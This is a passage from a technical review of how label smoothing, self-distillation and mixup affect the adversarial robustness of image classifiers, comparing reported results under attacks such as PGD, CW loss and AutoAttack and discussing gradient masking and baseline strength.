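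An invented example shows how following the average can make an attack fail. Suppose every wrong class trails the true class by 1 logit, roughly what heavy smoothing produces. Let u be a change to some group of pixels, limited to the range from −0.5 to 0.5. Relative to the true class, raising u by 1 lowers class A by 4 logits and raises each of the other eight wrong classes by 1. These effects sum to 8 − 4 = +4, so the cross-entropy attack raises u. At u = 0.5, the eight classes still trail by 0.5 and class A trails by 3, so the network still classifies the input correctly. An attack aimed at class A would instead lower u to −0.5, which raises A by 4 × 0.5 = 2 logits and puts it ahead of the true class by 1.

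Further steps do not correct the mistake, because as u rises, the eight classes become more probable and A less so, which pushes the gradient further in the wrong direction. If the attack starts below u = −0.14, however, A is already probable enough to reverse the gradient, and the attack succeeds. Success therefore depends heavily on the starting point and the step size. Ordinary random starts may not help much on a real image, because random changes to thousands of pixels tend to cancel out in the logits.

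An untargeted attack with the CW loss pushes toward the wrong class with the highest logit instead of averaging over all the wrong classes. It can still fail here because, when nine classes are nearly tied, the class with the highest logit may not have the closest boundary. A targeted margin attack tries each wrong class in turn and keeps any adversarial example that succeeds.

The problem disappears when there is only one wrong class, since there is nothing to average, and it is minor when one wrong class stands out. If one wrong class is 3 logits above the other eight, it gets about 70% of the weight in the sum, and cross-entropy behaves much like a targeted attack. Smoothing even reduces the risk that the gradient rounds to zero, because it keeps the probability of the true class away from 1.

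If label smoothing has left the wrong classes nearly tied, their ranking may not show which boundary is closest. AutoAttack should still be reliable on CIFAR-10, because its targeted attacks try all nine wrong classes. On CIFAR-100 they try only the nine highest-scoring of the 99 wrong classes, so AutoAttack could be somewhat less reliable there.

### Smoothing as a replacement for adversarial training

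Researchers first hoped that soft labels could replace adversarial examples. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that smoothing improved clean accuracy and robustness to several attacks, including FGSM and CW, without increasing training time.

Shafahi and colleagues found that smoothing needed help. On MNIST, networks trained with smoothing alone had a robust accuracy of 0% under 40-step PGD at a limit of 0.3 of the pixel range. Adding random Gaussian noise to the training images raised this to as much as 83.60%, compared with 93.20% for adversarial training. They also tried logit squeezing, which adds a penalty on large logits instead of changing the labels. On CIFAR-10, both methods seemed to do better than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network at 8/255:

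| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20, cross-entropy | PGD-20, CW loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 87.25% | 45.84% | 46.90% |
| Smoothing (α = 0.95) and noise | 90.70% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Logit squeezing and noise | 90.49% | 52.30% | 49.73% |

The smoothed network is eight points more robust than the adversarially trained one under cross-entropy but six points less robust under the CW loss. Its robust accuracy falls by 13 points when the attacker switches from cross-entropy to the CW loss, while the adversarially trained network's changes by only one. Another smoothed network, with α = 0.9, kept 33.89% robust accuracy under PGD-20 but only 2.04% under one-step FGSM, which is a sign of gradient masking.

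Shafahi and colleagues also tested their squeezed network against stronger attacks. Nine random restarts lowered its robust accuracy from 52.30% to 49.86%, and 1,000 PGD steps lowered it to 40.94%, which they acknowledge is below adversarial training. They still argued that the gradients were sound, because an attack with no perturbation limit brought accuracy to 0% and the loss around eight test images looked smooth along random directions. Neither check is strong evidence, since an unlimited attack can succeed even when a limited one moves in the wrong direction, and a loss that is smooth along random directions may not be smooth along the directions an attacker would use.

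Fu and colleagues ran a more demanding set of attacks on a WideResNet-34-10 trained with α = 0.9 and no noise. They chose that value because it gave the highest robust accuracy under PGD-20. The table compares it with an adversarially trained network at 8/255:

| Attack | Adversarial training | Smoothing only |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 86.83% | 94.74% |
| FGSM | 56.88% | 67.17% |
| PGD-20, cross-entropy | 51.24% | 74.83% |
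| PGD-20, CW loss | 50.73% | 74.10% |
| Margin attack on a new target class at each of 18 restarts | 50.34% | 25.02% |
| APGD-CE | 49.35% | 6.86% |
| Margin attack from 20 diversified starts (ODI) | 49.13% | 0.15% |

Output diversified initialisation (ODI) picks starting points that change the logits in different ways, whereas an ordinary random start only varies the pixels. ODI removed nearly all the apparent robustness. On the adversarially trained network, all the iterative attacks gave results within about three points of each other.

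Averaging over classes can explain only part of this failure, because trying the classes separately helped a great deal but still left 25%. APGD-CE follows the same cross-entropy loss as PGD-20 but left only 7%. Its main advantage is a very large first step, which can carry it out of the region where the gradient is misleading. Fu and colleagues concluded that the starting point mattered most, then the step size, then the loss, but said they had not found the underlying cause.

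They also tested the other two networks on adversarial examples made against an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network classified 85.15% of them correctly and the smoothed one only 8.15%. The smoothed network did far worse on these examples, which were made without access to it, than against white-box PGD, which is another sign of gradient masking. Smoothing alone keeps clean accuracy near that of ordinary training because it leaves the network about as vulnerable.

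### Smoothing with adversarial training

When the training images are themselves adversarial, the effect is smaller and more reliable. Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, compared one-hot and smoothed labels in otherwise identical adversarial training. Their own method, which softens the label in step with the perturbation, builds on this comparison. They used a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, with ten PGD steps in training and a limit of 8/255:

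| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, one-hot labels | 86.88% | 46.34% | 47.35% |
| Adversarial, λ = 0.9 | 87.64% | 50.29% | 50.30% |
| Adversarial, λ = 0.8 | 87.28% | 50.87% | 50.60% |

With λ = 0.8, robust accuracy rose by 4.5 points under PGD-20 with the cross-entropy loss and by 3.3 under CW-20, which is PGD-20 with the CW loss. More than a point of the gain therefore depends on the attacker's loss, as expected if smoothing makes cross-entropy gradients slightly less useful to the attacker. Under PGD-20, the same smoothing raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100, 1.5 on SVHN and 2.3 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Clean accuracy rose by about a point on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and fell slightly on SVHN.

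Lee and colleagues' baseline was probably weak. Their plain network's robust accuracy began to fall about halfway through training. This is known as robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy declines while the training loss still improves. Stopping training early avoids most of the decline. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested a plain network with the same architecture and the same penalty on large weights, saved at its most robust epoch. It had 52.08% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 47.69% for Lee and colleagues' plain network and 52.82% and 53.49% for their two smoothed ones. Other training details differ, but this suggests that early stopping would have provided most of the gain from smoothing.

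Pang and colleagues tested smoothing with early stopping in place. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five smoothing strengths and attacked it at 8/255. The PGD-1000 columns use ten restarts:

| Smoothing strength | Clean accuracy | PGD-1000, cross-entropy | PGD-1000, CW loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.52% | 52.31% | 50.55% | 48.51% |
| 0.1 | 82.69% | 52.85% | 50.59% | 48.76% |
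| 0.2 | 82.73% | 52.92% | 50.90% | 49.20% |
| 0.3 | 82.51% | 53.02% | 50.85% | 49.24% |
| 0.4 | 82.39% | 52.96% | 50.44% | 48.83% |

The best gain under AutoAttack is 0.7 points. At a strength of 0.4, smoothing still seems to add 0.65 points under cross-entropy but loses 0.11 under the CW loss, so the misleading effect persists after adversarial training, though it is now well under a point. Smoothing gave a similar result on a WideResNet-34-10, where a strength of 0.2 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.19% to 53.00%. Clean accuracy stayed within about 0.2 points throughout, so smoothing did not recover the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

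The small gain doesn't appear in every model. In a still larger WideResNet with a smooth activation function, AutoAttack accuracy went from 53.64% to 53.66% at a strength of 0.1 and to 53.39% at 0.2. Ordinary training settings matter much more. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved the WideResNet-34-10's AutoAttack accuracy by 3.5 points, with almost the same clean accuracy. A paper that compares its soft labels with a baseline trained under older settings can easily report a gain of that size that comes from the settings rather than the labels.

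Smoothing can also do harm. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) added extra images labeled by another classifier and smoothed only those labels. Robust accuracy fell, with no clear relation to the amount of smoothing, even though softer labels might be expected to help because some of the classifier's labels must be wrong.

### Are adversarial examples mislabelled?

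Uniform smoothing treats all wrong classes alike, although an adversarial perturbation pushes an image towards particular classes. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that one-hot labels on adversarial examples are therefore measurably wrong. They start from an image's true label distribution, which is the probability of each class given its exact pixels. A perturbation that makes a cat look slightly more like a dog changes this distribution, but training still uses the clean image's label. The mismatch acts as label noise, the usual term for wrong labels in a training set.

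Suppose that many nearly identical images have a true distribution of 100% cat, and that the perturbation changes it to 90% cat and 10% other classes. A tenth of the labels drawn from the new distribution would not be "cat", but training labels every image "cat", so about 10% of the training labels are wrong. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on this label noise that grows with the perturbation limit, when the limit is small, and with the ambiguity of the clean images.

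Label noise would explain robust overfitting. A network usually learns patterns shared by many images first and memorises individual exceptions later. If the labels are partly wrong, the network later fits their errors, and its accuracy on new images falls. One-hot labels make this worse because the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the labelled class, even on ambiguous images.

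Several experiments fit this account. Dong and colleagues made a fixed set of adversarial examples and trained a new network on them in the ordinary way, without further attacks. The network still overfitted when the perturbation limit was large, such as 16/255. Random noise of up to 80/255, which should not favour any class, produced no such overfitting. The overfitting weakened with smaller limits or clearer training images. In a large network, robust accuracy started to recover after about 1,000 epochs, a pattern researchers had previously seen in ordinary training on data with many wrong labels.

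The weak point is the idea of a true label. A person shown a cat with a change of 8/255 normally still sees a cat, and nobody can observe the "true" distribution for an image that would never occur naturally. Dong and colleagues prove that an adversarially trained network approximates this distribution, but the proof relies on having many training images close to one another. Few CIFAR-10 photographs lie within 8/255 of each other, so for real images the bound on the error is probably too large to be useful. The comparison with random noise also has another possible explanation, which is that adversarial perturbations, unlike random noise, contain structured patterns that a network could memorise.

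*NoiLIn* (2021) complicates the account further because it adds label noise to try to improve adversarial training. Each epoch, it flips the labels of a random part of the training set. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so for a given image, averaging the loss over fresh random flips is equivalent to training on a smoothed label. The model is also less likely to memorise wrong labels that change every epoch than ones that stay fixed.

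### Labels from a trained network

If the right label for an adversarial example is uncertain, another network can supply an estimate. This is called distillation. A teacher network produces probabilities, and a student network trains on them. In self-distillation the teacher has the same architecture as the student. The usual label blends the teacher's prediction with the one-hot label y:

$$q=r\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{teacher}}/T)+(1-r)\,y$$

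The share r sets how much weight the teacher's prediction gets, and the temperature T controls how soft that prediction is. If one class leads another by 2 logits, it is 7.4 times as probable at T = 1 and 2.7 times as probable at T = 2. Unlike label smoothing, the blend gives more probability to the classes that the image resembles.

*Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combined distillation, which smooths the logits, with weight averaging, which smooths the student's weights by keeping a running average of them during training. The full method used two pretrained teachers, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) found that weight averaging helps robustness but does not prevent overfitting by itself, because the average eventually includes the overfitted weights. Chen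 and colleagues checked for gradient masking with adversarial examples made against other networks. The smoothing-only network in Fu and colleagues' tests would have failed this check.

Dong and colleagues used only the adversarially trained teacher and kept Chen and colleagues' suggested settings of T = 2 and r = 0.5 as a baseline. Their own version automatically chooses the T and r that best predict the labels of adversarial examples in a separate validation set. On CIFAR-10 this gave T = 1.47 and r = 0.8, so the student relied mostly on the teacher.

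Temporal ensembling does not need a separate teacher. It keeps a running average of the network's own predictions for each training image across epochs, and adds a penalty when the current prediction departs from that average. If the network suddenly becomes very confident about an ambiguous image late in training, the average still reflects its earlier, less confident predictions, and the penalty pulls the new prediction back toward them.

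Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, use a running average of the weights as the teacher, so that teacher and student develop together. Their method, ADR, makes each label in four steps:

1. The averaged network predicts class probabilities P for the clean image, at a temperature that starts high and falls during training. Early predictions are poor, and the high temperature makes them nearly uniform.
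2. A share r, which rises during training, sets how far to trust the prediction.
3. If the averaged network prefers a wrong class, the method lowers r for that image by the difference between the wrong class's probability and the true class's.
4. The label is rP + (1 − r)y, and both the training attack and the training loss use it.

The third step ensures that the true class has the highest probability. If r = 0.9 and the averaged network gives 0.5 to a wrong class and 0.3 to the true one, the uncorrected label would put 0.45 on the wrong class and 0.37 on the true one. The correction lowers r to 0.7, so the label puts 0.35 on the wrong class and 0.51 on the true one.

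Wu and colleagues' reason to avoid ordinary networks as teachers comes from comparing the predictions of an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network was very confident on both clean and adversarial images. The adversarially trained network was much less confident on both, and its predictions changed far less under attack. A student that copies an ordinary teacher's confidence may therefore be learning something that conflicts with robustness.

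Using the soft label in the training attack can make the attack's gradient vanish. With a soft label q, the gradient becomes Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)∇zᵢ, which is zero when the network's prediction p matches q, leaving the attack no direction to follow. A random start and an imperfect match usually prevent this, but an attack based on the one-hot label would avoid the problem.

### What network-produced labels gain

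Both groups tested at 8/255 with AutoAttack and reported results for the epoch with the highest robust accuracy and for the last epoch. Dong and colleagues used a PreActResNet-18, while Wu and colleagues used a ResNet-18, so each method should be compared with its own baseline.

| Dataset and training | Clean, best epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | Clean, last epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
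| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| One-hot labels (Dong and colleagues) | 82.67% | 47.35% | 84.91% | 41.42% |
| Self-distillation, T = 2, r = 0.5 | 82.89% | 48.76% | 85.49% | 46.33% |
| Self-distillation, automatic T and r | 84.26% | 49.05% | 84.47% | 48.80% |
| One-hot labels (Wu and colleagues) | 82.52% | 48.81% | 83.77% | 43.19% |
| ADR | 82.41% | 50.38% | 85.08% | 47.18% |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| One-hot labels (Dong and colleagues) | 57.33% | 24.79% | 57.42% | 19.75% |
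| Self-distillation, T = 2, r = 0.5 | 57.24% | 25.77% | 60.04% | 23.58% |
| Self-distillation, automatic T and r | 58.80% | 26.36% | 59.05% | 26.24% |
| One-hot labels (Wu and colleagues) | 55.81% | 24.95% | 56.58% | 19.66% |
| ADR | 56.10% | 26.87% | 56.95% | 24.23% |

Automatic self-distillation raises AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.7 points over one-hot labels at the best epoch and by 7.4 points at the last epoch. Early stopping gives one-hot labels most of that last-epoch gain. The best epoch is the fairer comparison, since early stopping takes no extra computation.

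Early stopping lowers clean accuracy, and better labels help with this too. With one-hot labels on CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues' network had to give up either clean accuracy, which was 82.67% at the best epoch, or robustness, which was 41.42% at the last. With automatic self-distillation, the last epoch had 84.47% clean accuracy and 48.80% accuracy under AutoAttack, which are 1.8 and 1.5 points higher than with early stopping. Training with a smaller perturbation limit would have raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Self-distillation takes longer, since the teacher first needs a full run of adversarial training.

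ADR needs no such run, but on CIFAR-10 it improved only robustness at the best epoch, and its AutoAttack accuracy still fell 3.2 points by the end of training. Clean accuracy improved more on Tiny ImageNet, where Wu and colleagues added ADR to TRADES. At the best epoch, clean accuracy rose from 48.49% to 51.82% and AutoAttack accuracy from 17.35% to 19.17%.

These results support the label-noise account but do not settle it, because any target that stops rewarding extreme confidence should reduce memorisation, whether or not the one-hot labels were wrong. The comparison between the two versions of self-distillation is more informative. On CIFAR-10, the fall between the best and last epochs was 2.4 points with the fixed settings and only 0.25 with the automatic ones. The automatic version used a lower temperature, so its advantage did not come from flattening the teacher's predictions further.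 It may have come from the much lower weight that version put on the one-hot label.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that a hard, one-hot label trains the network to give the same answer for every perturbed version of an image, when its internal response should change gradually with the perturbation. Their method makes two randomly altered copies of an image, such as shifted or cropped versions, and attacks each one. It then blends the two adversarial examples and trains the network to match its prediction on the blend to a soft label, which consists of its predictions on the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions.

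They also reduce the perturbation for images very close to a class boundary, meaning those whose predicted class an attack can change with a tenth of the usual perturbation limit. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with a ResNet-18, weakening the perturbation on these images hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Weakening it on the remaining images sharply reduced robustness. This fits the label-noise account, since a full perturbation is most likely to make the label wrong for images nearest a boundary. It also suggests a different remedy, changing the image less while keeping its original label.

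## What mixup does without adversarial training

Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount without changing the image. Mixup changes both, softening the label in proportion to how much it alters the image. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues introduced it in *mixup* (2017), mainly to raise clean accuracy, but they also reported that it made networks more robust with almost no extra computation. The gain in clean accuracy has held up, but most of the robustness disappears under stronger attacks.

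### Blending images and labels

Mixup draws two training examples at random and averages both the images and the one-hot labels:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

When mixup blends a cat picture with a dog picture at λ = 0.7, a pixel with the value 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The label gives 0.7 to cat and 0.3 to dog, so the loss on the blend is lowest when the network predicts those probabilities.

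The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, whose density is proportional to [λ(1 − λ)]^(α−1). At α = 1, all weights are equally likely, so a fifth of the blends are at least 90% one image. At α = 0.2, about two thirds are. As α approaches 0, mixup turns into ordinary training. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.2 to 0.4 on ImageNet, where larger values kept the network from fitting its training data. The program blends each batch with a shuffled copy of itself, which takes very little time.

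Mixup raised the clean accuracy of a PreActResNet-18 from 94.4% to 95.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.4% to 78.9% on CIFAR-100. It also raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained for 200 epochs on ImageNet from 76.4% to 77.9%.

Mixup's gain depends on blending both the images and their labels. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison, using the better of two weight-decay settings for each method, ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy. Blending the images but keeping only the label of the more heavily weighted one also gave 94.8%, label smoothing on unblended images gave 95.0%, and mixup gave 95.8%.

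*Manifold Mixup* (2018) moves the blending inside the network. For each batch, training picks a layer at random from a fixed list, runs two sets of images up to that layer, and blends their activations and their labels. The blended activations then pass through the remaining layers. The update changes every layer, including those before the blend. If the list contains only the input, the method is ordinary mixup.

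CutMix, which Sangdoo Yun and colleagues proposed in 2019, pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights the labels by area. A 16-by-16 patch covers 256 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, so the label gives 0.25 to the patch's class and 0.75 to the other image's class. Each pixel comes from a single image, so CutMix avoids the overlaid images that mixup produces. Researchers have since used CutMix in adversarial training as well.

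### Straight lines between examples

Mixup trains the network to lower its cat probability from 1 to 0 in proportion to the distance along the straight line from the cat image to the dog image. Ordinary training sets targets only at the two ends, so the prediction may jump abruptly in between or pass through a third class. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with mixup and one without, at points between training images. The mixup network less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image, and its gradients with respect to the pixels were smaller.

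Smaller gradients suggest robustness, since a small change to the pixels then changes the prediction less. Suppose, for simplicity, that the cat and dog pictures differ by 64 colour levels at every pixel. Moving every pixel of the cat picture 8 levels towards the dog covers an eighth of the distance, so a network that had learned mixup's targets perfectly would still predict 87.5% cat. Such a network would be very robust to changes along the lines between training pictures.

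An attacker, however, can perturb an image in any direction, and the most damaging direction may not resemble the difference between two photographs. Adversarial training searches for that direction at every step, but mixup never does. Whether mixup makes a model robust therefore depends on how far the smoothness it teaches extends to directions it does not train on.

### Mixup as a penalty on gradients

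*How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) derives a partial answer. Its robustness analysis covers two classes, with labels y of 0 or 1. The network's logit for class 1 is f(x), the corresponding probability is p, and the loss is log(1 + e^f) − yf.

They begin by removing the soft labels. As with randomly flipped labels, training on 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog is equivalent, on average, to using the label "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. Each blend then has a single label, and its image is a picture of that class shifted partway towards another training image. Images with more weight in the blend supply the label more often, so the labelled image's weight follows Beta(α + 1, α), which favours larger weights. At α = 1, the other image makes up a third of the blend on average.

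Mixup is thus ordinary training on images perturbed towards other images. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) independently gave a similar description, in which mixup applies a fixed transformation to every image and label, then adds random perturbations that average to zero.

Next, Zhang, Deng and colleagues approximate the loss near each original image by a second-order Taylor expansion. Writing a for the share of the other image, r, they get

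$$L_{\text{mix}}\approx L+\frac{\mathbb E[a]}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}\mathbb E[r-x_i]+\frac{\mathbb E[a^2]}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\mathbb E\big[(\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}(r-x_i))^2\big]+R_3$$

where L is the ordinary loss and n the number of training images. The first added term depends on the slope of f towards the average image. The next one penalises steep slopes towards other training images, most heavily where the network is unsure. R₃ depends on the curvature of f. It is zero for networks made of ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, because such networks are linear in pieces. Since all the terms depend on where the training images lie, mixup acts as a data-dependent penalty.

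The same expansion of the worst loss within a Euclidean distance η of each image is

$$L_{\text{adv}}\approx L+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i |p_i-y_i|\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|+\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2$$

Both expressions penalise large gradients. Suppose that the images average to zero and that f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. The first mixup term then reduces to the average of (yᵢ − pᵢ)f(xᵢ), multiplied by E[a]. For a correctly classified image this is positive, and it grows with the length of the gradient. Mixup's approximate loss is therefore at least as large as the approximate adversarial loss for a per-pixel limit of

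$$\varepsilon_i=\mathbb E[a]\;c\;|\cos(\nabla f(x_i),x_i)|$$

where c is a lower bound on the root-mean-square pixel value of the images. Lowering the mixup loss lowers this upper bound on the adversarial loss. Lamb and colleagues later extended the argument to blends of adversarial examples.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The result rests on several assumptions:

- There are two classes, and training uses the logistic loss given above.
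- The network satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, which holds for ReLU networks with max-pooling if their layers add no constant offsets. Most practical networks do add them.
- Every training image is already on the correct side of the boundary.
- Both losses are close to their second-order approximations. Zhang, Deng and colleagues checked this for the mixup loss with two small models on a toy dataset, and the match was close.

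The third assumption fails early in training. For a misclassified image, the first mixup term changes sign, so mixup can encourage a larger gradient. *MixupE* (Zou, Verma et al., 2022) found such negative coefficients in the first phase of training on CIFAR-10. It also showed that mixup affects derivatives of every order, so a second-order formula omits part of its effect.

The perturbation limit in the bound is also probably tiny. Suppose α = 1, so that E[a] = 1/3, and c is 64 colour levels, which is plausible for photographs after subtracting the average image. The cosine between the gradient and the image would then have to be at least 0.375 for every training image to cover the usual limit of 8/255. Two unrelated directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.02, which gives a limit of about 0.4/255. Zhang, Deng and colleagues measured cosines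 above 0.8 for some points, but their data had only ten dimensions, and even then the smallest cosine after training was 0.061.

The upper bound also cannot fall to zero. With two equally common classes and α = 1, half the blends combine different classes, and no network can bring the average mixup loss below about 0.25. A misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so even at its minimum the bound would allow about a third of the training images to be misclassified under attack.

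Zhang, Deng and colleagues conclude only that mixup alone can help against small attacks, which they say tend to be single-step. The expansion uses derivatives at the clean image, as FGSM does, but PGD moves to points where the expansion may be inaccurate. They leave open whether combining mixup with adversarial training would protect against stronger attacks.

### Boundary thickness

A more geometric account comes from Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*. They measure how gradually a network passes from one class to another. Let x_r be a training image that the network assigns to class i, and let x_s be an adversarial version that it assigns to class j. On the line between them, let g be the probability of i minus the probability of j. The boundary thickness is the average length of the part of the line on which g lies between two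 chosen values:

$$\Theta=\mathbb E\Big[\|x_r-x_s\|\int_0^1 \mathbf 1\{a<g(x(t))<b\}\,dt\Big],\qquad x(t)=t\,x_r+(1-t)\,x_s$$

The experiments use a = 0 and b = 0.75. If the line has length 8 and g falls evenly from 1 to −1, then g is between 0 and 0.75 for three eighths of the line, so the thickness is 3. If the same even fall takes only a tenth of the line, the thickness is 0.3.

When g falls evenly along the line, ranges of g of equal width cover equal lengths of it, whereas any uneven fall crosses at least one range over a shorter length. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that the classifier with the lowest mixup loss makes the thinnest range as thick as possible. Across several architectures on CIFAR-10, mixup also gave thicker boundaries than ordinary training with weight decay, and training without weight decay gave the thinnest. Accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar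 corruptions was likewise highest with mixup and lowest without weight decay.

Boundary thickness did not bring much adversarial robustness. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-18 trained with mixup had 96.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 2.0% robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255, and 6.3% at 4/255. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was 0.1% at 4/255. They also tested noisy mixup, which sometimes replaces one of the two images with random noise and gives the noise its own class. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy to 11.7% at 8/255 and 25.7% at 4/255, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points. They did not report AutoAttack results, and even these robust accuracies are far below those of adversarial training.

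### One step against twenty

Lamb and colleagues attacked mixup networks with both FGSM and PGD. These are their results for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.57% | 43.08% | 0.17% | 0% |
| Mixup | 96.75% | 67.37% | 7.25% | 0.73% |
| Manifold mixup | 96.85% | 61.59% | 10.23% | 1.66% |
| Adversarial | 87.68% | 58.13% | 49.03% | 45.13% |

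Under FGSM, mixup raises robust accuracy by 24 points and beats adversarial training by 9 points, but under PGD-20 its robust accuracy is close to zero. Similarly, on SVHN, the WideResNet trained with mixup reaches 73.07% under FGSM and 1.22% under PGD-20. The network trained without mixup reaches 1.41% under PGD-20, and manifold mixup does slightly better, at 5.23%.

The FGSM gain cannot come from the upper bound, although the result seems to fit a theory that covers only single-step attacks. A bound on the worst-case loss within a perturbation limit would apply to every attack within that limit, including PGD. PGD-20 finds adversarial examples within 8/255 for more than 99% of the images, so the worst-case loss there is high. Mixup has made one large step along the initial gradient less effective, but a few smaller steps are enough to find adversarial examples.

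In the original mixup experiments on ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found that mixup raised a 101-layer ResNet's robust accuracy from 9.3% to 24.8% under FGSM, but only from 0.1% to 0.4% under an attack with ten smaller steps. Adversarial examples made against a different network were less harmful. On those from the ten-step attack, the mixup network had 59.1% accuracy and an ordinary one 42.7%. Such examples are a weak test because they exploit another network's errors.

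Unlike heavy label smoothing, mixup does not seem to make a network look more robust to a standard attack than it is. PGD fools the network without special starting points or a different loss, and white-box attacks reduce accuracy far more than transferred ones.

### A very small perturbation limit

Perturbations close to the size the theory covers would test it better. *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test, though its main subject is model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training images from a trained network. Zhang, Lan and colleagues found that mixup was a strong defence against this attack, so they checked whether the protection reduced adversarial robustness.

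The experiments used two collections of face photographs, FaceScrub with 530 people and CelebA with 1,000. The networks learned to identify the person in each photograph. One was a 152-layer ResNet, and the other was DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier ones. Both started from weights learned on ImageNet. Mixup used α = 2.5, which favours nearly equal blends. The perturbation limits were 0.0005 and 0.0025, which equal about 0.13/255 and 0.64/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as AutoAttack normally assumes.

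| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 0.0005 | AutoAttack, 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | Ordinary | 96.39% | 84.7% | 5.6% |
| | Mixup | 94.64% | 75.6% | 0% |
| FaceScrub, DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 97.11% | 94.5% | 26.0% |
| | Mixup | 97.75% | 85.8% | 0% |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | Ordinary | 91.78% | 70.7% | 3.7% |
| | Mixup | 87.67% | 58.9% | 0% |
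| CelebA, DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 89.91% | 84.3% | 18.7% |
| | Mixup | 89.34% | 73.7% | 0% |

At 0.0005, mixup lowered robust accuracy by 8.7 to 11.8 points. Lower clean accuracy explains part of the drop for the ResNets, but not for DenseNet-121 on FaceScrub, where mixup raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 8.7 points.

These results count against the general claim that mixup alone makes networks more robust to small perturbations. They do not contradict the theorem, because such networks violate its assumptions. Also, an upper bound on the mixup network's adversarial loss does not imply that an ordinary network does worse.

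A likely explanation is that mixup, like label smoothing, shrinks the true class's lead as well as the gradients. The networks' internal representations fit this explanation. On FaceScrub, mixup doubled the average distance between images of the same person from 0.10 to 0.20 and reduced the distance between different people from 0.48 to 0.37. With the identities closer together, a smaller change to an image may be enough to make the network mistake one person for another. However, faces and fine-tuned networks differ from the usual CIFAR-10 setting. Zhang, Lan and colleagues also tuned α to resist inversion, so a weaker blend might reduce robustness less.

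### Mixing at test time

Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) argued in *Mixup Inference* that mixup networks were not robust because nobody used their linear behaviour when classifying new images. Their method blends each test image with several randomly chosen clean images and averages the network's predictions on the blends. The test image usually has a weight of 0.6, which shrinks a perturbation of 8/255 to 4.8/255. The perturbation also ends up on a different image from the one the attacker designed it for.

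If predictions are linear, the test image's class can still be recovered. In the main version, the added images come from classes other than the one the network first predicts. For a clean image, the true class gets a probability of about 0.6 and the other nine classes get about 0.04 each. Real networks are less linear, and the blending lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 83.9% for a ResNet-50 trained with mixup. Robust accuracy under PGD-200 rose from 3.1% to 18.3%, against an attacker who did not know about the blending.

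The highest figures came from a network trained with interpolated adversarial training, which applies mixup to both clean and adversarial examples. Against the same unaware attacker, mixup inference raised its robust accuracy from 42.5% to 63.3% and lowered its clean accuracy from 89.7% to 84.2%. Much of that gain did not depend on mixup, because any random change that the attacker has not allowed for disrupts a carefully fitted perturbation. Adding Gaussian noise to the test images instead gave 53.5% robust accuracy, and random cropping and resizing gave 60.3%, both with clean accuracy close to 84%.

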